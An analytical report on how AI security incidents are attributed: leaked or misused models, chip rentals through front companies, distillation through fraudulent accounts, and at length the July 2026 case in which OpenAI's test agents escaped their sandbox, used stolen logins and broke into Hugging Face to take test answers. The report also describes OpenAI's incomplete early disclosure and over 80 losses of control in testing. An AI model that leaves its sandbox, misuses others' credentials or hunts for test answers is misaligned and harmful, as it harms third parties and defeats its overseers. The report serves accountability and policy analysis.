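News reports also use the word "leak" when no weights have left the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic let about 40 companies use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release widely because it was so good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private Discord group gained access on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls this a leak in its headline, but the group only used the model and did not obtain its weights.

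The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's web address from information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

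The public learned about the group because its members talked to Bloomberg and gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Nobody published their names, and reports at the time mentioned no penalty.

Attribution is easier in a case like this than after a weight leak, because the developer or its contractor still has logs, which grow as long as the misuse continues. The developer can also trace a login much as it would trace a marked copy, and can cancel it.

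A login has the same weakness as a mark, though, because it identifies an account that several people may share. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had. That remark is a guess about how easy it was to get in and isn't evidence of who did.

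### An alibi for everybody

When weights appear anonymously, anyone who could have leaked them can blame the others. An employee of the developer can blame a customer, a customer can blame a hacker, and a hacker nobody has identified can't be questioned. These excuses are believable because all three kinds of leak happen. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data but no weights, and that it had noticed part of the activity before they reported it. After an incident like this becomes public, an employee who leaked a model could plausibly blame an intruder.

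The Fireworks case gives a leaker even better cover. If one of the unfinished models appeared on a public site next year, the suspects would include the customer's staff, the staff of Fireworks and its cloud provider, whoever broke in during October, and anyone who bought the files from them. Most people would assume that the intruders had published it, so an employee of the customer who already wanted to leak the model could do it with much less risk than before the break-in. Baliga and colleagues found this effect in their model, where one aggressive suspect gives cover to the rest.

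A developer could use the same cover to pass off a deliberate release as a theft. It might do so if a law prohibited releasing a model but treated the victim of a theft more leniently, or if a government wanted to give an ally the model without appearing to. It would need only an anonymous account and a story about a break-in. Some people suspected Mistral of something similar before Mensch spoke, and they had only his word that they were wrong. Nothing suggests that he was lying, and Mistral had published other models legally, so it had little reason to fake a leak.

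Signs of a break-in can make it more likely that a developer staged the theft of its own model. Suppose that of 100 leaks that developers blame on thieves, 90 are real thefts and 10 are staged. Real thieves leave visible traces in 60% of cases, or 54 times, while developers who stage a theft always leave some for investigators to find. Of the 64 cases with traces, 10 are staged, or about 16%, compared with 10% of all the leaks.

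Evidence outside the developer's control is more useful. Fireworks could hardly have invented its break-ins, because outside investigators examined them, one went through another company's computers, and Google had described similar attacks on other companies a week before. The Cathedral researchers confirmed their own intrusion by reporting it. For NovelAI, the public has little more than the company's statement. Its takedown notices are consistent with a real theft, but they would also be an easy way to make a staged one look real.

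### One traced leak out of three

NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu are the three clear cases of a private model's weights reaching the public. A source was publicly announced only for miqu, which was Mistral's model. Even if these were a random sample of leaks, one traced leak in three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true tracing rate.

The publicly known cases are not a random sample. Weights on a public site are hard to overlook, so people hear about those leaks whether or not anyone traces them. But a spy who steals weights for a government's own use has no reason to post them, and the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice can choose whether to disclose the theft, and will probably find disclosure easier when it can name a culprit outside the company. Suppose developers discover 20 private thefts and trace five of them. If they announce four of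 the traced thefts and three of the other 15, the public will hear of seven thefts, four of them traced. The tracing rate will seem to be 57%, although developers traced only 25% of the thefts they discovered.

The cases provide even less evidence about whether tracing deters anyone. Mistral's customer may have dismissed the employee who leaked miqu, and Mistral may have dropped the customer, but neither company said so. Someone considering leaking a model can learn from miqu that a watermark may identify them, but not what would happen to them afterwards.

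## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the five days before its source was named

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the models were looking for the answers. Unlike whoever leaked miqu, OpenAI didn't know it was responsible for this serious intrusion, and it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

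### Who knew what, and when

Publications by both companies, including OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, show what each of them knew from day to day.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Detects the intrusion and stops it | Unaware |
| 16 July | Announces that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but does not know which model or whose | Learns of the intrusion from the announcement |
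| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Has named no suspect | Gets an alert about odd activity in its test environment and sees no connection |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already cancelled two of the logins OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face logins among files its models had stored, and realises that the two cases are probably the same |
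| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Announces that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's question to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The later written report gives a different date and is probably more reliable. On either date, an investigator might have taken the question as a sign of innocence. It was apparently sincere, but a guilty company could have asked the same question to find out how much Hugging Face knew.

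### What the victim could and couldn't tell

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

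These records showed what the intruder had done and in what order, but not which model was responsible. Hugging Face thought it could be a commercial model whose user had got around its safeguards, or an open-weight model with none. It also noticed that the software running the model resembled a tool for security research, but this ruled out few suspects because criminals use such tools too.

Hugging Face's evidence was also a poor guide to how many agents were involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, when people had assumed one or two. An investigator who had known this could have guessed that the operator had a lot of computing power.

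The best clue to the motive was what the agents took. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. Hardly anyone would want the answers to such a test unless their own model was taking it. In hindsight, this points to an AI developer or a research group, but Hugging Face already knew the source when it published the explanation on 27 July.

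### Where the trail led

Tracing the connections would have led to innocent people. The agents reached Hugging Face through a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. They also used other people's logins, including 14 for Hugging Face found in a public dataset. An investigator would have come first to Modal, then to its customer and the owners of the logins, much as the Solar Sunrise investigators came to an internet provider in the Emirates.

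There is no public sign that Hugging Face suspected any of them. But some of the blame was misplaced even after OpenAI came forward. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal first appeared to be another hacked company, until Hugging Face amended its account on 29 July to say that Modal's own systems were never compromised. The next day, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published another correction about the maintainers of ExploitGym, who had played no part in running OpenAI's test. A government looking for someone to punish during those two weeks could have found several plausible candidates who were not responsible.

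### How the two companies made the match

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. The overlap wasn't conclusive, because some of the logins the agents used had been on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the outside account where OpenAI's models had stored their files and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

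So Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI before OpenAI admitted it was the source. OpenAI's report doesn't cover when Hugging Face noticed the server name or how it interpreted it. The name could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim of the same intruder, which was partly true, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI as the source in another week, or it might have mistaken OpenAI for only a victim and sent it a warning.

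OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That accurately describes the alert on 19 July, but most readers would conclude that OpenAI had traced the intrusion unaided. The State of California later argued that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's August report supports an account between these two, since each company had half of the evidence.

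The first public accounts didn't seem to describe the same break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the companies gave materially different versions of how the intruder got in. The matching records still make a false confession very unlikely, though such a discrepancy would normally be a reason to doubt a confession, because people sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out.

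### Activity that OpenAI's first account left out

OpenAI's statement of 21 July left out earlier activity that later reports described, and OpenAI's August report confirms some of it. On 13 May, an agent used somebody else's login to search Hugging Face for a file. On 26 May, agents used six such logins to request a new repository on Hugging Face's site, and one agent then set up a small program there. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion starts on 9 July.

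OpenAI says the May activity came from unrelated research and that the company has no evidence linking it to the July intrusion. This may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked. METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days, who looked mostly at the period 7–13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation.

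*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The company has since told dozens more organisations that its agents had been inside their computers. Some may not have known until then, in which case OpenAI's admission revealed both the intrusion and its source. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI still hasn't provided details of every incident it knows about. Investigators who rely on a developer's admissions learn only about the incidents it has found and chosen to disclose.

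### When does it pay to confess?

A company that discovers it was responsible for an intrusion must decide whether to admit it. Suppose admitting it costs $20 million and being exposed after keeping quiet costs $100 million (both figures are made up). Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. OpenAI's chance of exposure was probably much higher by the evening of 20 July, because Hugging Face had the name of its server and now knew that OpenAI had the same logins. OpenAI may have come forward on principle anyway, but we can't tell from this case what it would have done if the victim had no clues.

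If lawsuits raised the cost of confessing to $60 million, keeping quiet would be cheaper unless the chance of exposure was above 60%. To bring that threshold back to 20%, a government would have to raise the penalty for concealment to $300 million. A government that depends on companies to report themselves therefore needs to penalize concealment much more heavily than the accident itself.

OpenAI's admission also prompted one from Anthropic. According to Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own tests, found three cases in which a model had carried out an attack, and disclosed them on 30 July.

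### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier, a security expert, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had done the same thing. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. The timing makes this easy to believe. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) says that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models.

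To the victim, an accident at a Chinese laboratory would have looked the same as a deliberate attack, with stolen logins, a hidden base and thousands of commands. Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that there was "no malicious intent". He had reason to believe this, because OpenAI was a customer, its records matched his company's, and it could be sued in American courts. A Chinese company would have had more trouble convincing people of the same explanation, and officials in Washington would probably have asked whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack.

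But a crisis would have required a suspect, and Hugging Face's evidence hadn't led it to name one by 20 July. A Chinese company that expected a crisis would have had a strong reason to say nothing, so suspicion might have lasted for months without a finding. China could also have been blamed for something that happened elsewhere. If the records had shown that the intruder was a Chinese open-weight model, its user could have been in any country, including the United States. Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model that week to investigate the attack.

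The reaction in China is the closest thing to a real test. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found that some Chinese commentators quickly presented the incident as another case of a dangerous American AI out of control. This was far from a crisis, but China had little reason to start one because the main victim was an American company.

### Prosecution, lawsuits and subpoenas

Schneier also asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control across the early internet and led to a conviction under that law. One of his readers answered that prosecutors proved intent in Morris's case, but OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Morris wrote and released a program to get into other people's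 computers, though he didn't mean it to do so much damage, whereas OpenAI's staff told their models to attack targets inside a closed test, and there's no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, but no criminal charge had become public by early December 2026. The consequences so far have been inquiries and civil lawsuits. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). On 30 September, an AI safety group asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The group claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI called the claim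 meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court order, the profits from the risky practices, and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, but the claim about misleading the public could involve many more violations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

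The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the intrusion. So even after someone admits responsibility, it can be unclear which rules apply.

All of these actions began after OpenAI named itself as the source, so no investigator had to prove who was responsible. They are weak evidence of how a government would fare against a company that denied responsibility.

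### Deterring someone who doesn't know

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a suspect with an opportunity to attack compares what it would gain with the extra risk of punishment. Nobody at OpenAI made that comparison on 9 July, because nobody there knew there was anything to decide. A threat to punish intrusions, however credible, could not have stopped this one directly. Questioning OpenAI on 14 July wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because OpenAI would have sincerely denied being behind the intrusion.

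The threat of a penalty could still have influenced earlier decisions. On 27 June, an alert drew OpenAI staff's attention to odd behaviour by models taking ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The company now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If there had been a heavy penalty for letting a test get out, somebody might have kept the tests off for longer.

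Such a penalty would punish carelessness, so a government wouldn't have to prove intent, but it would still have to find the careless party. The penalty could also discourage companies from investigating themselves. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records, and a company that expected to be punished for what it found might choose not to search.

OpenAI was also unusually well placed to discover that it was responsible. It had monitoring software, a security team, outside investigators and a victim that answered its messages. A hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight on an open-weight model may have none of these. If that agent broke into a company's systems, the hobbyist might delete the logs to free up disk space, read about the intrusion a week later, and have no reason to connect it to the agent.

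## Front companies, cloud resellers and who is renting the chips

A hobbyist who runs an agent on rented chips can delete the agent's logs, but the company that rented out the chips still has records of which account used them, for how long and who paid. Those records lead to the hobbyist if the account is in the hobbyist's name. The account may instead belong to a reseller that rented the chips and then rented them out again.

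Nested tenancy means renting computing power through a chain of resellers, each of which knows only its own customer. The water-plant model's fine-tuner rented from a data centre in Malaysia through one reseller in Singapore. Most of the public evidence about such chains concerns Chinese companies. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 its rules generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. Reporters and officials have tried to find out which companies did. Most of these renters seem to have been doing ordinary commercial work, but the cases are still evidence of how hard it is to identify a tenant.

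### What each link can see

A long chain might have six links, although one company often fills several of these roles.

| Link | What it supplies | What its records usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The servers | Serial numbers, delivery addresses and the company that leases the servers |
| Data-centre operator | Space, power and cooling | Power use and who enters the building |
| Cloud firm | Remote access to the chips | Account names, payments, login addresses, and how many chips each customer uses and for how long |
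| Reseller | An account with the cloud firm | Its own customer's name and payments |
| Front company | A name for the contract | Who set it up and who sends it money |
| Actual user | The code and data | What the chips are doing |

The cloud firm is in the best position to notice a large project. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that it already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time. A company that sells chips can do neither once it has shipped them.

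A cloud bill shows only how much computing a customer did. A thousand chips rented for a month produce much the same invoice whether the customer trained a weather model or one that attacks water treatment plants. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that cloud firms generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to.

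The beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls a company, is also hard to identify. If the cloud firm asks who its customer is, the reseller can truthfully give its own name. If the reseller then asks its own customer, the front company can produce a genuine certificate of registration with local directors. Because each company asks only about the next one, the owner can stay hidden without anyone forging a document.

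### A chain through Tokyo

The Japanese company Datasection rents out large clusters of Nvidia chips. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that nearly all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026, 30.5 billion yen, came from one customer, the Tokyo company NauNau Japan. Datasection has described the company behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers, citing a duty of confidentiality.

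The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Wccftech, identified that company as China's Tencent, citing people familiar with the arrangement. They said a customer with more than $1.2 billion in contracts had access to "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. Tan says the customer had access to all 15,000.

An investigator starting at the data centre would easily find Datasection, whose published accounts would lead to NauNau. The investigator could not then identify the beneficial owner, because the next contract is private. Datasection probably knew who the customer was, since it could describe the customer's business. A government able to demand the contract could therefore have got one step further than someone reading the accounts.

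Even that step might not have identified the actual user. Tencent runs a large cloud business and could rent the chips to its own customers, and Datasection and NauNau would have no records of them. No report suggests that Tencent has done so, but a contract with a cloud company doesn't rule it out. The arrangement was legal when it became public.

Investigators can also know who is renting chips without knowing who owns them. In 2024, Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. A company in Hefei won the contract, but the documents didn't name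 the cloud firm providing the servers, and the reporters couldn't identify it.

Four of the 11 organisations named Amazon's cloud service as their provider but bought access through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, paid a company called Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an account. Providing such access didn't break American rules. Another of the organisations, Zhejiang Lab, said it never went through with its purchase, so a tender doesn't prove that a rental took place.

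### Open tenants and doubtful landlords

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, seems to have made little effort to hide from its provider. *The Wall Street Journal* traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which paid around $100 million for 32 racks. PC Gamer reports that Indosat bought them after securing its Chinese customer, and that the chips reached China. Tan and Tom's Hardware say instead that the chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

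Tan argues that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This may understate what INF Tech could do. At about 40% of their rated speed, the chips would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of about GPT-4's scale, though well short of the leading models of 2026.

In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* described a Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a new Malaysian company. Renting them was generally lawful at the time. The switch hid the developer from anyone who had only the contract. A subsidiary's ownership records normally lead to its parent, but a new company may have no visible connection to China. The data centre's staff may still have known who they were dealing with.

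Sometimes the size of an order reveals a bigger customer behind it. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani had owned before. The committee treats such rentals as a gap in the law rather than a violation.

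The records of a single AI model may also be split between two countries. ByteDance and Alibaba trained models in other companies' data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. They could then run the finished models on Chinese chips at home. Any further training on Chinese users' private data had to happen in China because the data couldn't leave the country. The overseas data centres' records would therefore cover only part of the project.

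Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is a more doubtful case. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, so there was less doubt about who Megaspeed's customers were than about Megaspeed itself. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of its directors were in China. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports questions about whether it is a front for the Chinese government.

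Alibaba had also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. A loan doesn't make the lender a shareholder, so a search for shareholders would miss Alibaba, even though a lender that can seize the business may have a lot of influence over it.

The location of the chips is also disputed. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. American officials suspect that some went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies. Locating every chip still wouldn't show who was logged in to them.

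### Splitting a training run

A developer can also hide the size of a project by splitting it among several cloud providers. Suppose the project needs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which Heim and Egan propose that cloud firms verify a customer's identity. This would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days at about 40% of their rated speed, and almost any cloud firm would notice a customer that large. If the developer rents equal shares from five firms, each sees a customer using 5,800 chips to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

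Heim and Egan call this structuring, the banking term for breaking a deposit into amounts too small to report. It is harder with computing than with cash because the five sites have to keep exchanging updates to the same model over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. Work that needs little coordination, such as generating training data, is easier to split.

The most direct way to discover a split run is to add up the developer's bills from all its cloud providers. Heim and Egan propose that cloud firms share information about customers approaching the threshold, using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection. This would let two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. But if the developer signs the five contracts through five front companies, the firms will have no customer name in common. Comparing bank accounts, login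 addresses or beneficial owners would work better, unless the developer had separated those as well. Regular data traffic between the five sites, starting and stopping at the same times, would be another clue.

Payments have exposed front companies in smuggling cases. The House Select Committee lists a prosecution in Los Angeles over at least 21 shipments of restricted chips, in which the money allegedly came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than the stated customers. In another case, a property company in Tampa allegedly used $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to export Nvidia chips. Payments could also expose a front company that rents chips, if an investigator already suspects it and can see its bank records.

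Comparing servers' power needs with local data-centre capacity can show that a claim about where they are running is false, but it can't identify who is running them. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to believe that OBON was running them all there.

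Loan documents can be more specific. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which then rented them out inside China to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes this. If the filings are accurate, the servers were in China in breach of American export rules, and the chain came to light because a company in it needed a loan.

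### Rules for finding out who the customer is

Know-your-customer rules would require cloud firms to verify who their customers are and who controls them, as banks must. Heim and Egan want these checks only above 10²⁶ operations, so that ordinary customers are unaffected. They would bar companies on the Entity List, a US government blacklist, from renting that much computing power, but would not bar all customers in China. For smaller customers, they propose that the government collect regional totals from cloud firms every six months, which might reveal many small Chinese accounts growing at once.

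In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud firms to verify the users of large AI models and report customers who trained a model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Baptista and colleagues wrote about it later that year.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to the remote use of chips, including chips in American data centres. If the Commerce Department then issued regulations, cloud firms would have to check that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate. It passed a revised version in January 2026, which had not become law when Tan wrote in May. In June, two members of the House introduced a milder bill that would let cloud firms report suspected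 misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

The Commerce Department went ahead without either bill. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from those countries. Those already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Because the rule covers computing power provided indirectly, going through a reseller such as NauNau no longer makes a legal difference.

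Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100 chips or 330 of the B200 chips in the Tencent deal. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the threshold. The rule adds together the performance of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. A customer could still stay under the threshold by spreading its work over unconnected data centres, but 15,000 B200 chips would require about 45 of them.

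The guide adds that the government makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal. Lawyers generally considered the known cases legal at the time, but the government may now disagree about some of them.

The rule has two weaknesses as a way of identifying users. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so a tenant who deceives the supplier may not trigger it. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. ByteDance runs such a system and also trains language models. To tell the two uses apart, a data centre would have to inspect the workload or rely on the customer's description of it.

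The rule would not have helped with the water-plant model. Fine-tuning it on 64 H100 chips for a week would have reached about a twelfth of the rule's threshold and less than a six-thousandth of the one that Heim and Egan favour. If the fine-tuner lived outside the listed countries and didn't work for anyone based in them, the rule wouldn't have applied whatever the size of the run.

### Ownership below one half

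A separate American rule, the Affiliates Rule, would automatically extend the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any business in which it owns at least 50%, the threshold cited in DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The STOP Shells Act, which the House Select Committee supports, would write the rule into law.

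A fixed ownership threshold is easy to check, but companies can easily stay under it. Inspur, a Chinese company on the blacklist, owns one-third of the parent of Aivres, which sold the servers in the INF Tech case. That stake alone would not bring Aivres under the Affiliates Rule. Alibaba's loan would not have made Megaspeed an affiliate either, even if Alibaba had been on the blacklist.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends requiring disclosure of beneficial owners throughout the chain of resellers and customers. It also recommends tracking individuals, because the founders and staff of spyware companies often reappeared at new companies after their old ones attracted attention. Tracking would make a new front company with familiar directors easier to recognise, but would help less if the directors were local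 people with no history in the business.

### The cost of checking, and what open rental reveals

Tan cites assessments by a US government watchdog that the Bureau of Industry and Security is already overstretched enforcing the rules on physical chips, so most of this checking would fall to the cloud firms. They would have to pay for it and would lose some customers. They also have a reason not to check thoroughly, because they might find that they have to turn away their biggest customer.

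Cloud firms already record who their customers are and how much computing they use, because they need both for billing. Rules that depend on what the customer is doing, as the exemption for recommender systems does, create a bigger privacy problem than rules that use only those records.

Foreign data centres might also avoid the paperwork by buying Chinese chips, which the American government does not control. Tan thinks this is a real long-term danger but notes that Chinese suppliers currently have very few AI chips to export. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that customers might move to countries with looser rules, and advised the United States to coordinate with its allies. China might also retaliate. When the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs.

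Leaving chip rentals unrestricted can also help anyone trying to watch Chinese developers. American law lets the government collect information from American cloud firms about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that trains a model on those firms' chips may reveal something about the model. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. Tan also thinks Chinese companies probably rent in other countries because Washington can collect less there, which may already have limited that value. The Information has reported that Google and Microsoft rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in data centres outside China, and such rentals from American firms may be the most useful to American intelligence.

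The argument is therefore strongest for rentals from American firms and weakest for those from companies such as Megaspeed. The November rule covers chips sent abroad, so it probably doesn't apply to rentals inside the United States, where surveillance is easiest.

Banning tenants can make them harder to identify. INF Tech had little reason to deceive Indosat while the rental was legal, but a company that needs a licence and expects to be refused has a strong reason to rent through a front. A government that mainly wants to know who is training large models might learn more from a register that tenants can safely sign than from a ban.

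### How many tenants stay hidden

Reporters and officials discovered these tenants in several ways. People familiar with the deal named Tencent, and tender documents listed the universities. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg used customs records to count Megaspeed's imports. Each method depends on an insider willing to talk or a document that someone had to file. A renter that paid its staff well, borrowed nothing and used a front company would leave much less to find, and nobody knows how many such renters there are.

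Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, the known cases are part of a very large business. But the estimate covers how many chips Chinese users have and doesn't measure how many of those users their providers could identify.

The known cases are also a poor guide to the future, because most of the tenants were large companies acting legally. The licensing deadline of 17 February 2027 will provide some evidence about other tenants, because data centres that apply for licences will have to identify their Chinese customers to the US government. Those that don't apply may have no such customers, or may have some that they are hiding or don't know about.

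## Accusations that one developer copied another's model

Companies that sell access to AI models face the same problem as data centres, because the customer on an account may be a reseller acting for someone else. American developers have complained since early 2025 that Chinese competitors use such accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The technique is legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object when a competitor distils their models without permission and under false names, though Fortune (2026) describes a debate over what counts as fraud and what is normal industry practice.

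### From thousands of accounts to one company

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Anthropic first had to work out which accounts belonged together. The only prompt it published, in approximate form, is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would look harmless from one customer. It looked suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it. The accounts in the DeepSeek case also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns.

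Shared payments suggest that accounts have a common operator, but not who the operator is. To identify the operators, Anthropic used internet addresses, metadata (technical details that accompany a request) and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Metadata that identifies a developer's researchers would be strong evidence, but Anthropic published none of it. TechInformed reported soon afterwards that none of the three companies had responded.

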